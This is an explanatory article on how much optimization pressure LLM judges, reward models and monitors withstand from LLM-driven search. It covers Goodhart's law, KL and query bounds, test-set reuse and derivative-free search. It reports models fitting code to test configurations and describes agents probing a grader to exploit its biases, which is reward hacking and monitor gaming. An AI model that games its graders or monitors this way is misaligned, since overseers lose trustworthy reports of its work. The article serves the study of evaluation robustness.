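# How much optimization pressure LLM judges and monitors can take from LLM-driven search

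## What happens when one language model searches for what another will approve?

A large language model (LLM) is a program trained on huge amounts of text to continue a piece of writing, which lets it answer questions, write code and carry out tasks on a computer. At first people checked the output of these models, but language models now do much of the checking. They score answers, pick the better of two drafts and monitor other models for signs of trouble. Other language models try one answer after another and keep those that score well. Because the score is an imperfect measure of quality, a long enough search can find answers that score well but aren't good.

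### Judges, reward models and monitors

A grader here is any learned model whose output people use as a score or a verdict. The most familiar kind is the judge, an ordinary language model prompted to evaluate something. It is given a task, one or more outputs and often written criteria. *Can We Trust This Evaluation?* (2026) lists its usual answer formats as a pairwise comparison, a numerical score, or a critique that follows a rubric (a written list of weighted criteria). In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), for example, a judge returns A, B or a tie when comparing two responses, and a number from 1 to 10 when rating a single response.

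A reward model takes a task and one output and returns a single number. Developers train it on preference data, typically records of which of two answers people liked better, and then use its scores to train another model. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, describes this scoring as compression, because the reward model has to reduce what people want, which depends on context and trade-offs, to one number.

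A monitor takes a record of what an AI system did, such as the commands it ran or the reasoning it wrote before acting, and returns a flag or a suspicion score. A low suspicion score is equivalent to a good mark from a judge. A monitor's mistakes can be more serious than a judge's, since they may let through sabotage rather than a poor essay.

LLM graders replace people mainly because people are slow and expensive. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human opinions on 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. Annotators earned $25 an hour on average and took 12 minutes per pair, which comes to $5 a pair and about 440 hours in total. They spent part of that time writing reasons for their judgments on five criteria, so a bare preference would cost less. But a search that needed this kind of opinion on a thousand candidates would take 200 hours of annotators' time,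 and would have to pause after every batch. By contrast, *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026) put 2,377 student essays before a panel of twelve LLM judges several times, logging 110,571 calls.

LLM judges are a rough substitute for human judges. Sunkavalli's judges correlated with human marks at only 0.47 to 0.56, and the harshest and most lenient judges differed by 219 points on a 1,000-point scale when marking the same essays. In the seven-language comparison, the best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, matched the human label 68.8% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have matched it 66.0% of the time. The gap is wider on a measure that gives rare labels equal weight, where Gemini scored 49.4 and always choosing the most common label scored 28.3. Neither study tested the newest models, which may do better.

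A judge's errors mislead a search only when they differ between candidates. A judge that marks every essay 100 points too low still ranks the essays correctly, so a search that follows its ranking still favors the better essays.

### The search loop

The loop has four steps:

1. Propose. A language model writes one or more candidates: an essay, a prompt, a piece of code.
2. Score. The grader returns a number or a verdict for each. Every such request is a query.
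3. Keep the best. The program holds on to the candidate with the highest score and drops the others.
4. Propose again. The language model sees the survivor, the earlier scores and perhaps the grader's comments, and writes new candidates.

A search loop is an LLM optimizer when a language model, rather than a program making random changes, proposes new candidates after seeing earlier results. *A Systematic Survey on Large Language Models for Evolutionary Optimization* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) describes such systems as repeatedly generating candidate solutions in natural language by reasoning over previous solutions and feedback. It also covers systems in which a conventional algorithm runs the search and the language model only supplies the variations. According to the survey, a language model on its own often does worse than classical algorithms and copes badly with large numbers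 of numerical variables. These limitations matter less when the thing being optimized is text.

The grader is a black box throughout the loop. The optimizer gets the grader's answers but not its weights, the internal numbers that determine how it behaves. Someone with the weights could calculate which small change would raise the score fastest, but the optimizer has to try changes and see how the grader scores them. Most customers of commercial models are in the same position, because the companies sell the models' answers and don't release the weights.

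### Where the result of the search ends up

The search's results must be stored somewhere to be useful, and Wahi distinguishes three places: model weights, selection among samples, and persistent text.

Reinforcement learning stores what the search learns about the grader's preferences in the weights of the model that writes the candidates. Training adjusts these weights to make the kinds of output that scored well more likely. The grader can remain a black box because only the writer's weights change. The changes carry over to later tasks, and it is hard to tell from the weights what the model has learned.

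Selection does not change the model that writes the outputs. In best-of-n, the simplest version, the model writes n outputs and the program keeps the one with the highest score. Nothing carries over to the next task, which uses the same model and the same selection rule.

Persistent text is text that later runs reuse, such as a prompt, a set of worked examples, a file of notes or a program. It has the advantage that people can read it, compare versions and restore an old one. But the length of a change is a poor guide to its effect, since one added line can alter a model's behaviour far more than a long addition. A misleading instruction in a shared prompt can also spoil every answer written under it, rather than just one.

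If a grader rewards length without checking correctness, training makes the writer wordier, selection keeps the wordier drafts, and prompt search adds an instruction to elaborate. No part of the loop has to understand the flaw, because keeping whatever scores highly is enough to exploit it. Wahi cites a production system in which a revised prompt raised a judge's pass rate from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting the judge's preferred vocabulary, with no gain in how precisely the system identified defects.

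Of the three, training can change a model the most, but Wahi argues against ranking them by danger on that basis. A small change may lead to outputs that the grader misjudges, while a large one may avoid them. Distance from the starting behaviour, usually measured by KL divergence (a gap between two probability distributions), therefore does not by itself determine the danger.

### Three rounds with an essay judge

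In an invented example of how this kind of search can go wrong, a judge marks essays out of 100, and the average mark from a panel of careful readers counts as the true quality. The judge agrees with the panel except on length. It adds one point for every 50 words above 500 and subtracts one for every 50 words below. On essays of 400 to 600 words, its mark is always within two points of the panel's, and anyone who tested it on such essays would call it excellent.

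The search starts from a 500-word essay with a true quality of 60. In each round, the language model proposes three revisions of the current essay, and the program keeps the one the judge scores highest. The program has no access to the true quality of any version.

| Round | Revision | Words | True quality | Judge's score | Kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | None | 500 | 60 | 60 | |
| 1 | Answers an obvious objection | 600 | 66 | 68 | Yes |
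| 1 | Cuts loose sentences | 450 | 64 | 63 | |
| 1 | Repeats the argument at the end | 700 | 59 | 63 | |
| 2 | Adds a long worked example | 800 | 68 | 74 | Yes |
| 2 | Sharpens the main claim | 600 | 70 | 72 | |
| 2 | Pads the introduction | 750 | 64 | 69 | |
| 3 | Cuts the example to its core | 600 | 71 | 73 | |
| 3 | Adds a piece of evidence | 850 | 69 | 76 | |
| 3 | Expands every paragraph | 1,300 | 63 | 79 | Yes |

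In the first round, the judge and the panel would pick the same essay. In the second, the judge picks an essay with a true quality of 68 over one with 70, though its pick still improves on the last essay kept. In the third, the search discards its best essay so far, with a true quality of 71, and keeps one with 63. Over the three rounds, the judge's score, which is the proxy score in this search, rises from 60 to 68, 74 and 79, while true quality rises from 60 to 66 and 68, then falls to 63. Researchers call that last stage, in which the proxy score still rises while true quality drops, overoptimization. The judge applies the same rule in every round, but the sort of essay that reaches it changes.

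The tilt towards length is fairly realistic, though not every judge has it. Mikhailov and colleagues found that ten of their twelve judges preferred the longer response more often than people did. *Judging the Judges* (2026) tested five judges on pairs containing an original answer and a padded version of it. Three favored the padded version, with bias scores between +0.24 and +0.44, where zero means no preference. A Claude model in the same test leaned slightly against the padding, at −0.12. The three judges that favored padding were also good at telling a complete answer from one cut short, so a judge can be biased towards length and still be able to recognize quality.

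Length carries some information in ordinary writing. *LLM Essay Scoring Under Holistic and Analytic Rubrics* (2026) found a correlation of 0.71 between human marks and word count in one collection of student essays. For marks given by the language model it tested, the correlation was 0.47.

A good rubric may remove judges' bias toward longer answers. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) compared two families of writers, one of which wrote answers about 2.3 times as long as the other's. Six judges working from a rubric gave the two families nearly equal average scores, 0.875 and 0.868. Among answers to the same question, longer ones scored higher because they covered more of the criteria. This is good evidence about two styles of writing, but a search for padding that looks like coverage would be a harder test of the same judges.

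### Goodhart's law

The essay search is an instance of Goodhart's law, after the economist Charles Goodhart, who observed in 1975, in a paper on British monetary policy, that statistical regularities tend to collapse once someone leans on them for control. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) quotes the popular version: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Neither wording explains why this happens. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, separate several mechanisms, and three of them matter most for graders:

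- Regressional: whoever selects for a high score selects for the error in the score as well as for quality.
- Extremal: hard selection pushes outputs into a region where the old relation between score and quality no longer holds.
- Adversarial: an agent with goals of its own exploits what it knows about the measure.

*Embedded Agency* (2019) illustrates the regressional form with a basketball team that drafts players on height alone. Tall players are better on average, but the tallest is probably not the best. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable with any inexact measure. It is also fairly easy to correct for, because someone who knows roughly how large the errors are can lower their estimate of the winner's quality in advance. The second round of the essay search shows the effect on a small scale, with length deciding the choice between two decent revisions.

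The 1,300-word essay is closer to the extremal form. People had checked the judge on essays of 400 to 600 words, and its good record there was not evidence of how well it would judge an essay more than twice as long. *Embedded Agency* describes this form as harder to anticipate because behaviour changes sharply as the search gets stronger.

Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate the adversarial form with a possibly legendary story from colonial India, in which the authorities paid a reward for dead cobras and people began to breed them. The essay search would become adversarial if the language model inferred from the scores that longer essays are rated higher, and then deliberately padded its essays.

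Goodhart's law also has a causal form, in which acting on the measure breaks its link to the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) uses length as its example. Informative answers tend to be long, so a reward model may learn to give longer answers higher scores, but making an answer longer does not make it more informative.

### Why the question has become pressing

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* did not cover the adversarial form, because the models in its experiments were not capable enough to work against a grader deliberately. The paper warned that its findings might no longer hold once models were. Four years later, language models do a good deal of skilled work without supervision. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that in October the company's agents (AI systems that carry out tasks over many steps) completed without help 46%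 of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) pointed out that some of the rise may come from researchers choosing better what to delegate, because the mix of tasks changed between those months.

Agents produce more work than people have time to read, so more of it goes to LLM judges and monitors. An agent that can run a research task can plausibly also study its grader by changing one feature at a time and recording how the score changes. This takes far fewer tries than finding a flaw by chance.

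With the invented essay judge, the essays began to get worse after two rounds of search, or six scored candidates. We can't look up the corresponding number for a real grader, because the true quality of the work is what the grader is meant to estimate. How much search can a learned grader take before its mistakes, rather than the quality of the work, determine the score?

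## How is optimization pressure measured?

Researchers measure search against a grader by how far it has moved the writer's outputs from their starting point, by the number of requests to the grader, or by the amount of information in the grader's replies. The same search can look large by one measure and small by another. A limit on how much search a grader can take, such as "6 nats" or "250 queries", therefore means little unless we also know how the search worked and what feedback it received.

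### Distance from the starting model

For any prompt, a language model gives a probability to every text it might write. Training and selection change those probabilities, and KL divergence (short for Kullback–Leibler) measures the size of the change. If p is the starting distribution and q the new one, then

KL(q ‖ p) = the average of log( q(y) / p(y) ) over outputs y drawn from q.

With natural logarithms, the unit of divergence is the nat. A divergence of one nat means that outputs drawn from the new distribution are about 2.7 times as likely under it as under the old one, taking the geometric mean. The divergence is zero only when the two distributions are identical, and it is infinite if the new one can produce an output that the old one could not.

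For best-of-n we can work the divergence out with pen and paper. Give each possible output a rank u between 0 and 1, equal to the share of the model's outputs that score no higher. A single draw is equally likely to land at any rank. The best of n draws falls below u only if all n draws do, which has probability uⁿ, so the winner's rank has density n·uⁿ⁻¹. A single draw has density 1 everywhere. The divergence is therefore the winner's average of log(n·uⁿ⁻¹), or log n plus (n − 1) times the average of log u. That last average is −1/n, which gives

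KL = log n − (n − 1)/n.

| Draws (n) | Divergence by the formula, in nats |
|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 |
| 1,000,000 | 12.8 |

In best-of-n sampling, going from a thousand draws to a million takes a thousand times as much compute and adds 6.9 nats of KL divergence. The largest best-of-n run in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* used 60,000 draws.

Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula is only an upper bound, though many papers used it as if it were exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one of which scores higher. With many draws, the higher-scoring output is selected almost every time, but its probability has only risen from one half to nearly one, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9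 nats at a thousand draws and keeps rising with more draws.

The derivation above fails there because it assumes that the model almost never writes the same thing twice. Beirami and colleagues also showed that if no output has probability above δ, the formula is too high by at most 2n(n − 1)δ. If no version of an essay has a probability above one in a billion, the error is at most about 0.002 nats at a thousand draws. The formula can be badly wrong for a multiple-choice answer.

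KL divergence works best for comparing runs of one method on one model, and is a poor way to compare methods. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, it grew with the logarithm of n for best-of-n but roughly with the square of the number of steps for reinforcement learning, which needed far more KL divergence for the same gain. One reason is that a model can change its style in ways the grader ignores, which increases KL divergence without changing the score. The two methods looked more alike when compared at equal proxy scores.

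In practice, companies that sell access to a model may also withhold the probabilities that the calculation needs. If a search first rewrites a prompt and then applies best-of-n, the formula covers only the second step. Wahi points out that we can't simply add a figure for the first step, because KL divergences don't add up the way distances do.

### Small moves can be worse than large ones

Distance limits the damage if the grader's error (its score minus the true quality) always lies within a range of width M. Wahi shows that a move of d nats can then change the average error by at most M·√(d/2). By a standard result called Pinsker's inequality, such a move shifts at most √(d/2) of the probability from some outputs to others, and each unit of probability shifted can change the average error by at most M.

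This guarantee is only useful for small amounts of optimization. For a grader that scores from 0 to 1 and never underrates anything, M is 1, and the search must stay within 0.02 nats to keep the change in average error below 0.1. At 2 nats, which best-of-20 exceeds, the limit is 1, and the change could never be larger than that anyway.

It is also only an upper bound, and a search that goes further may do less harm. In Wahi's counterexample, all three possible outputs are worthless, but the grader wrongly gives the second one full marks.

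| | Output 1 | Output 2 | Output 3 | KL from start | Average overrating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grader's score | 0 | 1 | 0 | | |
| Starting probabilities | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.33 |
| After a large move | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.280 | 0.15 |
| After a small move | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.27 | 0.013 | 0.40 |

The large move has about twenty times the divergence of the small one, but it more than halves the overrating because it takes probability away from the blind spot, whereas the small move adds probability there.

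True quality can't fall in this example because it is zero throughout. Wahi gives another example with five outputs of differing quality, from which we can calculate the effect of drawing two outputs and keeping the higher-scoring one. Average true quality starts at 0.31. It rises to 0.48 with a grader that overrates two rare outputs, but falls to 0.18 with a grader that overrates an output the model already writes half the time. The divergence is below 0.2 nats in both cases. So a limit on divergence protects against a grader's blind spot only if the overrated outputs are far from what the model normally writes, and usually nobody knows which outputs are overrated.

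Limits on prompt edits are even weaker. Wahi's inequality applies to changes in the model's output, so it can't be used with a count of prompt edits. Many small edits can also add up across rounds.

### Counting queries

Optimization pressure in a search over prompts or programs can be measured by the number of requests to the grader, which is easy to record and cap. Such a search often has no convenient distribution to compare with its starting point.

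The number of queries matters much more when they are adaptive, meaning that the search chooses each candidate after seeing earlier scores. Suppose someone writes k prompts in advance and scores them all on the same n test cases. Some will score well by chance, and the largest gap between a prompt's score on these cases and its long-run average grows like √(log k / n). For 1,000 prompts and 10,000 cases, that is about 0.03 on a scale from 0 to 1, leaving out constants. With adaptive queries, the gap can grow like √(k/n), which is 0.32 for the same numbers.

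*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) shows how a leaderboard score can rise without any skill at the task. In its example, competitors predict hidden yes-or-no labels, and a leaderboard (a public table of scores) reports how many they got right. Random guesses get about half the labels right, and some do slightly better by luck. A majority vote among the lucky guesses combines their small advantages, so it scores well on the labels behind the leaderboard but no better than chance on any others.

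If optimization pressure is measured by the number of calls, searches that behave very differently can get the same score. *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026) gave several prompt optimizers 250 calls each. One, GEPA, ended 86% of its 105 runs with the prompt it had started from, while two others rewrote the prompt every time.

An optimizer's results also depend on the feedback it receives. The optimizer in the same paper normally sees three examples of failures when it revises a prompt. In one test, a ranked tally of the kinds of failure replaced one of these examples, while the budget and acceptance rule stayed the same. The final test score on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several documents, fell from 74.3% to 53.8%. On another benchmark it fell by only 2.3 points. The HotpotQA scorer does not name kinds of failure, so the tally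 was probably nearly empty and less useful than the example it replaced. These figures come from three runs per benchmark and measure real performance rather than exploitation of a grader, but they suggest that the number of queries is a rough measure of optimization pressure at best.

### Counting what each reply gives away

Some replies give a search far more information than others. *Critique-GRPO* (2025), a study of training models on written feedback, uses three kinds of feedback on maths problems. The simplest states only that the solution is incorrect. The second adds the right answer, and the third goes through the solution step by step before giving a verdict.

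Information theory measures these differences in bits. A pass/fail verdict carries at most one bit (0.69 nats), a whole-number mark from 1 to 10 at most 3.3 bits, and one from 0 to 100 at most 6.7. A score between 0 and 1 with five decimal places can carry 16.6 bits. A critique of 100 tokens (words or pieces of words) drawn from a vocabulary of 100,000 could in principle carry 1,660 bits, though most of that would be ordinary English that gives the search little information about the grader.

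These values are maximums, and predictable replies carry less information. If a grader passes 99% of the outputs it grades, its verdicts carry about 0.08 bits each on average. The search gets a lot of information from a rare failure but almost none from each pass.

We can study the effect of feedback by varying it and holding everything else fixed. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) let models submit answers to a task repeatedly under two conditions. In one, the only reply was "Your answer has been saved". In the other, the model learned whether each answer was correct (or, on a medical benchmark, how much partial credit it earned) and stopped once it had a fully correct one. The paper treats feedback as a major factor in whether a model can use a large budget well. Without feedback, a search can still produce a thousand candidates, but it has no scores to guide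 it.

Measuring pressure in bits also gives an upper bound on the chance that a search ends with a misleading score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) derives this bound by counting the replies the search could receive. Replies totalling b bits can form at most 2ᵇ different sequences. The search's choices depend on which sequence it receives, so there are at most 2ᵇ candidates it could end up with. If each candidate has at most a probability p of a misleading score, the probability that the search ends with one is at most 2ᵇp.

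With 1,000 test cases, for example, the chance that the score of a prompt fixed in advance is off by more than 0.1 is at most about 4 in a billion. After 20 bits of feedback, this limit is a million times higher, or about 0.4%, which most people would accept. After 30 bits it is above 100%, so it guarantees nothing. Twenty bits allows twenty pass/fail verdicts or three marks out of 100. It also allows a thousand verdicts if the search stops at the second failure, because there are only about 500,000 ways to place up to two failures among a thousand replies. Dwork and colleagues used this idea to build a checking procedure called SparseValidate.

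This measure's weakness is that it weights all bits equally. A judge's remark that an essay "could be more developed" may point the search towards the judge's bias for length, but a remark about a misplaced comma that carries the same number of bits would not.

### Reusing a fixed set of test cases

Most searches over prompts and programs score every candidate on the same test cases, since new ones cost money. A candidate may score well partly because it happens to suit those cases, so a search that keeps the highest scorer will tend to keep lucky candidates.

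Russo and Zou (2015), in *How much does your data exploration overfit?*, tie the size of this effect to information. When a candidate's score is an average over n cases, the expected gap between the winner's score and its long-run average is at most

σ·√(2I/n).

Here σ measures how much results vary from case to case, and is at most one half for pass/fail results. I is the mutual information, in nats, between the choice of winner and the scores on this test set. Roughly, it measures how much the choice of winner depended on which cases happened to be in the test set. If the search chooses a winner without using the scores, both I and the bias are zero. The result assumes that extreme scores are no more common than in a normal distribution with spread σ, which holds for any score with fixed upper and lower limits.

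Picking the best of m candidates uses at most log m nats, the same logarithm as in the best-of-n formula. So choosing the best of 1,000 prompts could inflate the winner's score by up to 19 percentage points on 100 pass/fail cases, and by up to 1.9 points on 10,000 cases. The bias is smaller if one prompt is clearly better than the rest, because that prompt would win on nearly any set of cases.

An adaptive search accumulates information with each query. Russo and Zou suggest adding random noise to each reply so that it reveals less. In their model, where scores follow a normal distribution and the noise grows with each query, the error after k queries is of order k^(1/4)/√n. With exact replies, the error can be of order √(k/n).

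The reusable holdout of Dwork and colleagues reveals information more selectively. The searcher can study one set of cases freely but can query a second set, the holdout, only through a program called Thresholdout. For each candidate, the program compares the average scores on the two sets. If they are close, it returns the score on the open set, and the searcher learns only that the two agree. If they differ by more than a threshold, it returns the holdout score with some noise and deducts one unit from a budget, B. When the budget reaches zero, the program stops returning scores.

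To keep every answer within τ of the truth over k queries, the holdout needs a number of cases proportional to log k/τ² and, for large B, roughly to √B. It can therefore answer very many queries as long as few of the candidates have overfitted the open set. The proof assumes that the cases are drawn independently from one population and that scores lie between 0 and 1.

In a test with simulated data, an analyst chose 500 of 10,000 meaningless variables to predict random labels. The measured accuracy was over 63% on an ordinary holdout of 10,000 cases that the analyst had also used to choose the variables, although no classifier could beat 50%. Thresholdout's estimate was correct to within its tolerance of about four points. This result is encouraging, but the proof doesn't cover it because Thresholdout ran with looser settings than the proof requires.

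Blum and Hardt's Ladder mechanism is simpler. It announces a new score only when a submission beats the previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the old best. Since scores run from 0 to 1, a margin of 0.05 allows about twenty improvements, regardless of the number of submissions. The proof relies on the number of bits needed to record which submissions improved and by how much. That is about 360 bits for a thousand submissions at that margin, while a thousand exact scores with five decimals could reveal 16,600.

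The Ladder's error is at most of order (log(kn)/n)^(1/3), and Blum and Hardt prove that no method can do better than √(log k / n). The guarantee covers only the best score so far. It again assumes that cases are independent, and also that each entrant has one account. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) found that the number of test cases required grows in proportion to the number of accounts a participant holds. Fifty AI agents that each have their own Ladder and share what they learn would be much like one person with fifty accounts.

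The table compares these rates for 1,000 queries and 10,000 test cases. It leaves out constants and slowly growing factors, so the numbers show relative size only.

| Replies to the search | Order of the error | For k = 1,000, n = 10,000 | Main condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact scores, candidates fixed in advance | √(log k / n) | 0.03 | No adaptation |
| Exact scores, adaptive search | √(k/n) | 0.32 | Worst case |
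| Noisy scores (Russo and Zou) | k^(1/4)/√n | 0.06 | Normally distributed scores |
| Reusable holdout (Dwork and colleagues) | B^(1/4)·√(log k / n) | 0.08 if B = 100 | Few overfitted candidates |
| Ladder (Blum and Hardt) | (log(kn)/n)^(1/3) | 0.12 | One account; best score only |

At a million queries, the figure for the Ladder has barely changed, at 0.13, while the figure for noisy scores has risen to 0.32. The figure for exact scores is above 1, which makes it meaningless.

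In practice, searches usually do much less damage than these worst cases allow. When Blum and Hardt replayed 1,785 submissions from a real photo-rating competition, they found little overfitting even on the ordinary leaderboard, and the Ladder produced nearly the same ranking. *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026) also notes that reusing a benchmark often causes less overfitting than the theory permits, but it still proposes a stricter method for self-improving agents. The agent learns only whether each change was accepted, and the statistical test accounts for every possible history of these decisions.

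One explanation is that useful discoveries tend to be short. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) tests this with two AI agents. The first searches with access to a validation set, then passes a short prompt to the second, which gets the training data but neither the validation set nor the first agent's code. A general idea, such as a better way to clean the data, should still help the second agent, but gains that depend on quirks of the validation cases should mostly disappear because those quirks don't fit in a short prompt. The paper also reports that the same agents can be steered into overfitting by giving them access to the validation data itself.

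*Gaming Without an Attacker* (2026) reports that frontier models writing programs in a search loop fit their code to the particular test configurations, even though nothing in their instructions encourages cheating. The mild results of human competitions may therefore not hold when a language model can read the test cases and write code around them.

### Errors that more test cases don't remove

All the bounds on test-set reuse compare a score on some test cases with the average score that the same grader would give on fresh ones. They don't involve true quality at all. We can split the total error of a reported score into two parts:

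reported score − true quality = (score on these cases − the grader's long-run average) + (the grader's long-run average − true quality).

The first bracket is sampling error, which shrinks as the number of test cases grows. Search makes it worse by selecting candidates that scored well by chance. The second is the grader's systematic error, which does not change with the number of cases.

Wahi (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle*, reports what looks like a large sampling error in a search that tuned a judge. A language model repeatedly rewrote the judge's instructions to make its ratings of code quality match reference ratings. On the 15 code directories used for tuning, the judge reached 80% exact agreement (12 matches). With the same instructions, it reached 51.9% on the full set of 54, which includes those 15. This implies 16 matches among the other 39, or 41%.

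With only 15 cases, picking the best of just ten sets of instructions could inflate agreement by up to 28 points on average, by Russo and Zou's bound, which is also the size of the drop. But some of the drop may come from a change of rater. Senior engineers rated the 15 directories, while a model rated the other 39 after its developers had tuned it to within 0.3 points of the engineers on average. If the ratings are whole numbers, up to three in ten of the model's could differ from an engineer's. We can't separate the two causes using the published figures.

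Testing on more directories would have exposed the inflated 80% sooner, but it would not have corrected the judge's leniency, which Wahi describes as a consistent direction of error. The judge gave 4 out of 5 for robustness to a service that kept reserving memory without releasing it, a fault that eventually crashes the program. A human expert gave it 1. The judge also praised other code for its defensive error handling when that code silently discarded every error. If the judge makes this mistake whenever it sees such code, testing it on ten thousand directories will only measure more precisely how much it overrates that code.

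The same goes for the invented essay judge that favours longer essays. A prompt that produces 1,300-word essays gains 16 undeserved points whether it is tested on ten questions or ten thousand. A reusable holdout would confirm the inflated score, because the judge inflates it equally on both sets of questions, and the Ladder would count it as a genuine improvement. To detect the inflation, someone has to compare the judge's marks with an assessment that doesn't favour length in the same way.

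## How many tries does a search need if it sees only scores?

Derivative-free optimization is the study of search that uses only a function's values, not its slope. At each step, the search either tries a point and gets its value, or compares two points and gets which one is better, and then picks the next point. Engineers use it when each value comes from a physical experiment or a slow simulation. An LLM optimizer with a black-box grader also gets only scores or comparisons.

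The results usually give a convergence rate, which bounds the error after T queries. The error is the gap between the function's best value and its value at the point the search returns. When the function is a proxy score, a convergence proof therefore guarantees only that the search ends close to the highest score the grader would give to anything, whether or not the work deserves it. With the invented essay judge, a search that provably converges on the top score will favour very long essays.

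An upper bound is a number of queries that is enough for a particular algorithm, while a lower bound is the least that every possible algorithm needs on the hardest function of a given type.

### What a slope is worth

The theorems treat a candidate as a point described by n adjustable numbers and call n the dimension (some papers write d). Most also assume that the function is convex, which means bowl-shaped, with no separate hollow where a search could get stuck. By convention the search looks for the lowest point, so for a grader we can flip the sign of the score to make the highest mark the lowest point.

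The gradient is the list of slopes at a point, one for each of the n settings, and a search can use it to change them all at once. A search that sees only scores can estimate the gradient by nudging one setting at a time, which takes n + 1 scores. We might therefore expect it to need about n times as many queries as a search that sees gradients.

Noise in the scores makes the slope harder to estimate. Suppose the search changes a setting by a small amount h, and the scores vary randomly and independently with standard deviation σ. The difference between two scores then has a standard deviation of √2·σ, so the estimated slope, which is that difference divided by h, has a standard deviation of √2·σ/h. If h is very small, the noise hides the slope. A larger h reduces the noise but can make the estimate inaccurate, because the slope may change over that distance.

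### Noisy scores and noisy comparisons

Jamieson, Nowak and Recht (2012), in *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization*, worked out how much a search loses to noise. They studied strongly convex functions, which curve upwards at least as fast as some fixed parabola, and whose slope also changes at a limited rate. The search can ask for a noisy score,

E(x) = f(x) + w,

where f(x) is the function's value at the point x and w is a random error with average zero and variance σ². For a grader, f is its own long-run average mark. A consistent bias towards length is part of f, so it doesn't count as noise.

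Alternatively, the search can ask which of two points, x and y, is better. The reply is correct with probability at least

1/2 + min{δ₀, μ·|f(y) − f(x)|^(κ−1)}.

Here |f(y) − f(x)| is the gap between the two values, μ sets how quickly the reply's reliability grows with the gap, and δ₀ (at most 1/2) caps the guaranteed edge over a coin toss. The exponent κ (at least 1) sets how that edge depends on the gap for close pairs. If κ = 1, the edge stays fixed however close the pair, and if κ = 2, it shrinks in proportion to the gap.

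For noisy scores, Jamieson and colleagues proved that no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below

c·√(nσ²/T)

on every function of this type, for n of at least 8 and large enough T. The constant c depends on the type of function but not on n or T.

Counting information shows where the formula comes from. Suppose the search faces one of about 2^(n/8) bowls that differ only in where the bottom lies. To find the bottom, it has to identify the bowl, which takes information proportional to n. If no two bowls differ by more than Δ in value at any point, one reply with normally distributed noise provides at most Δ²/(2σ²) nats of that information. T replies provide at most T times as much, which is on the order of n only when Δ is at least about σ·√(n/T). The search can't reliably distinguish bowls closer than that, and choosing the wrong one leaves an error of about Δ.

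Rearranging the bound shows that a search needs at least c²nσ²/ε² queries to reach an error of ε. Halving the error quadruples this minimum, and reducing the error from 8 points to 1 multiplies it by 64. Halving σ cuts the minimum to a quarter. But asking a judge four times and averaging its marks doesn't reduce the total number of queries needed, because it halves σ but uses four queries for each averaged score.

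Cutting the dimension tenfold divides this lower bound by ten, but the true reduction in tries is probably larger. The algorithm that Jamieson and colleagues propose has an error of order √(n³σ²/T), ignoring logarithms, so with a tenth of the dimensions it needs a thousandth of the tries to reach the same error. Shamir showed in 2013 that the best possible error for some smooth, strongly convex problems is of order n/√T, which would cut the tries by a factor of 100.

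For comparisons, the lower bound is of order (n/T)^(1/(2(κ−1))) when κ is above 1, and exp(−c₂T/n) when κ equals 1, where c₂ is another constant. The cost of a more accurate answer depends heavily on κ:

| κ | Edge over a coin toss as the gap shrinks | Lower bound on error | Queries needed to halve that bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Stays fixed | exp(−c₂T/n) | A fixed number more, proportional to n |
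| 1.5 | Falls with the square root of the gap | n/T | 2 times as many |
| 2 | Falls in proportion to the gap | (n/T)^(1/2) | 4 times as many |
| 3 | Falls with the square of the gap | (n/T)^(1/4) | 16 times as many |

Comparing two scores with normally distributed noise gives κ = 2. In that case, a search that uses only which score was higher improves with T at the same rate as one that uses the scores themselves. This is because candidates near the optimum differ by much less than the noise, so their exact scores add little information beyond their order.

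Suppose a judge's marks for the same essay vary from run to run with a standard deviation of 5 points. If two essays' average marks differ by 10 points, marking each essay once will rank them correctly 92% of the time. If the averages differ by 1 point, that falls to 56%, and getting back to 92% takes 100 marks per essay instead of one. Most of the marks needed for a precise search therefore go to comparing essays of nearly equal quality.

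The algorithm of Jamieson and colleagues uses only comparisons. It picks one setting at random and searches along it by narrowing the range that can contain the lowest point, repeating each comparison until the answer is reliable. With κ = 1, the number of repeats stays about the same throughout the search, and the error falls like exp(−c₂√(T/n)), a little slower than the lower bound. With κ = 2, the number of repeats grows as the points get closer. Comparing two points of exactly equal value could go on forever, so the algorithm also tries a third. In a strongly convex function, three equally spaced points on a line can't all have nearly the same value.

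A judge that always gives the same reply to the same request has no noise in this sense, even if its judgment is poor. Making a judge deterministic may make its scores easier to reproduce, but it also gives the search a less noisy signal to optimize.

### The price of dimension

*Optimal rates for zero-order convex optimization* (Duchi, Jordan and colleagues, 2014) studies noise that comes from the test cases. The search tries to minimize average loss over random cases, and it can score two candidates on the same case. In a prompt search, that would mean trying two prompts on the same question. If the question is unusually hard, both scores drop, and subtracting one from the other removes most of the effect.

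To estimate the gradient, their method chooses a random direction Z, scores the current point and a point a small step u away in that direction, and multiplies Z by the difference in scores divided by u. Any one estimate is crude, but the average over many directions is close to the true gradient.

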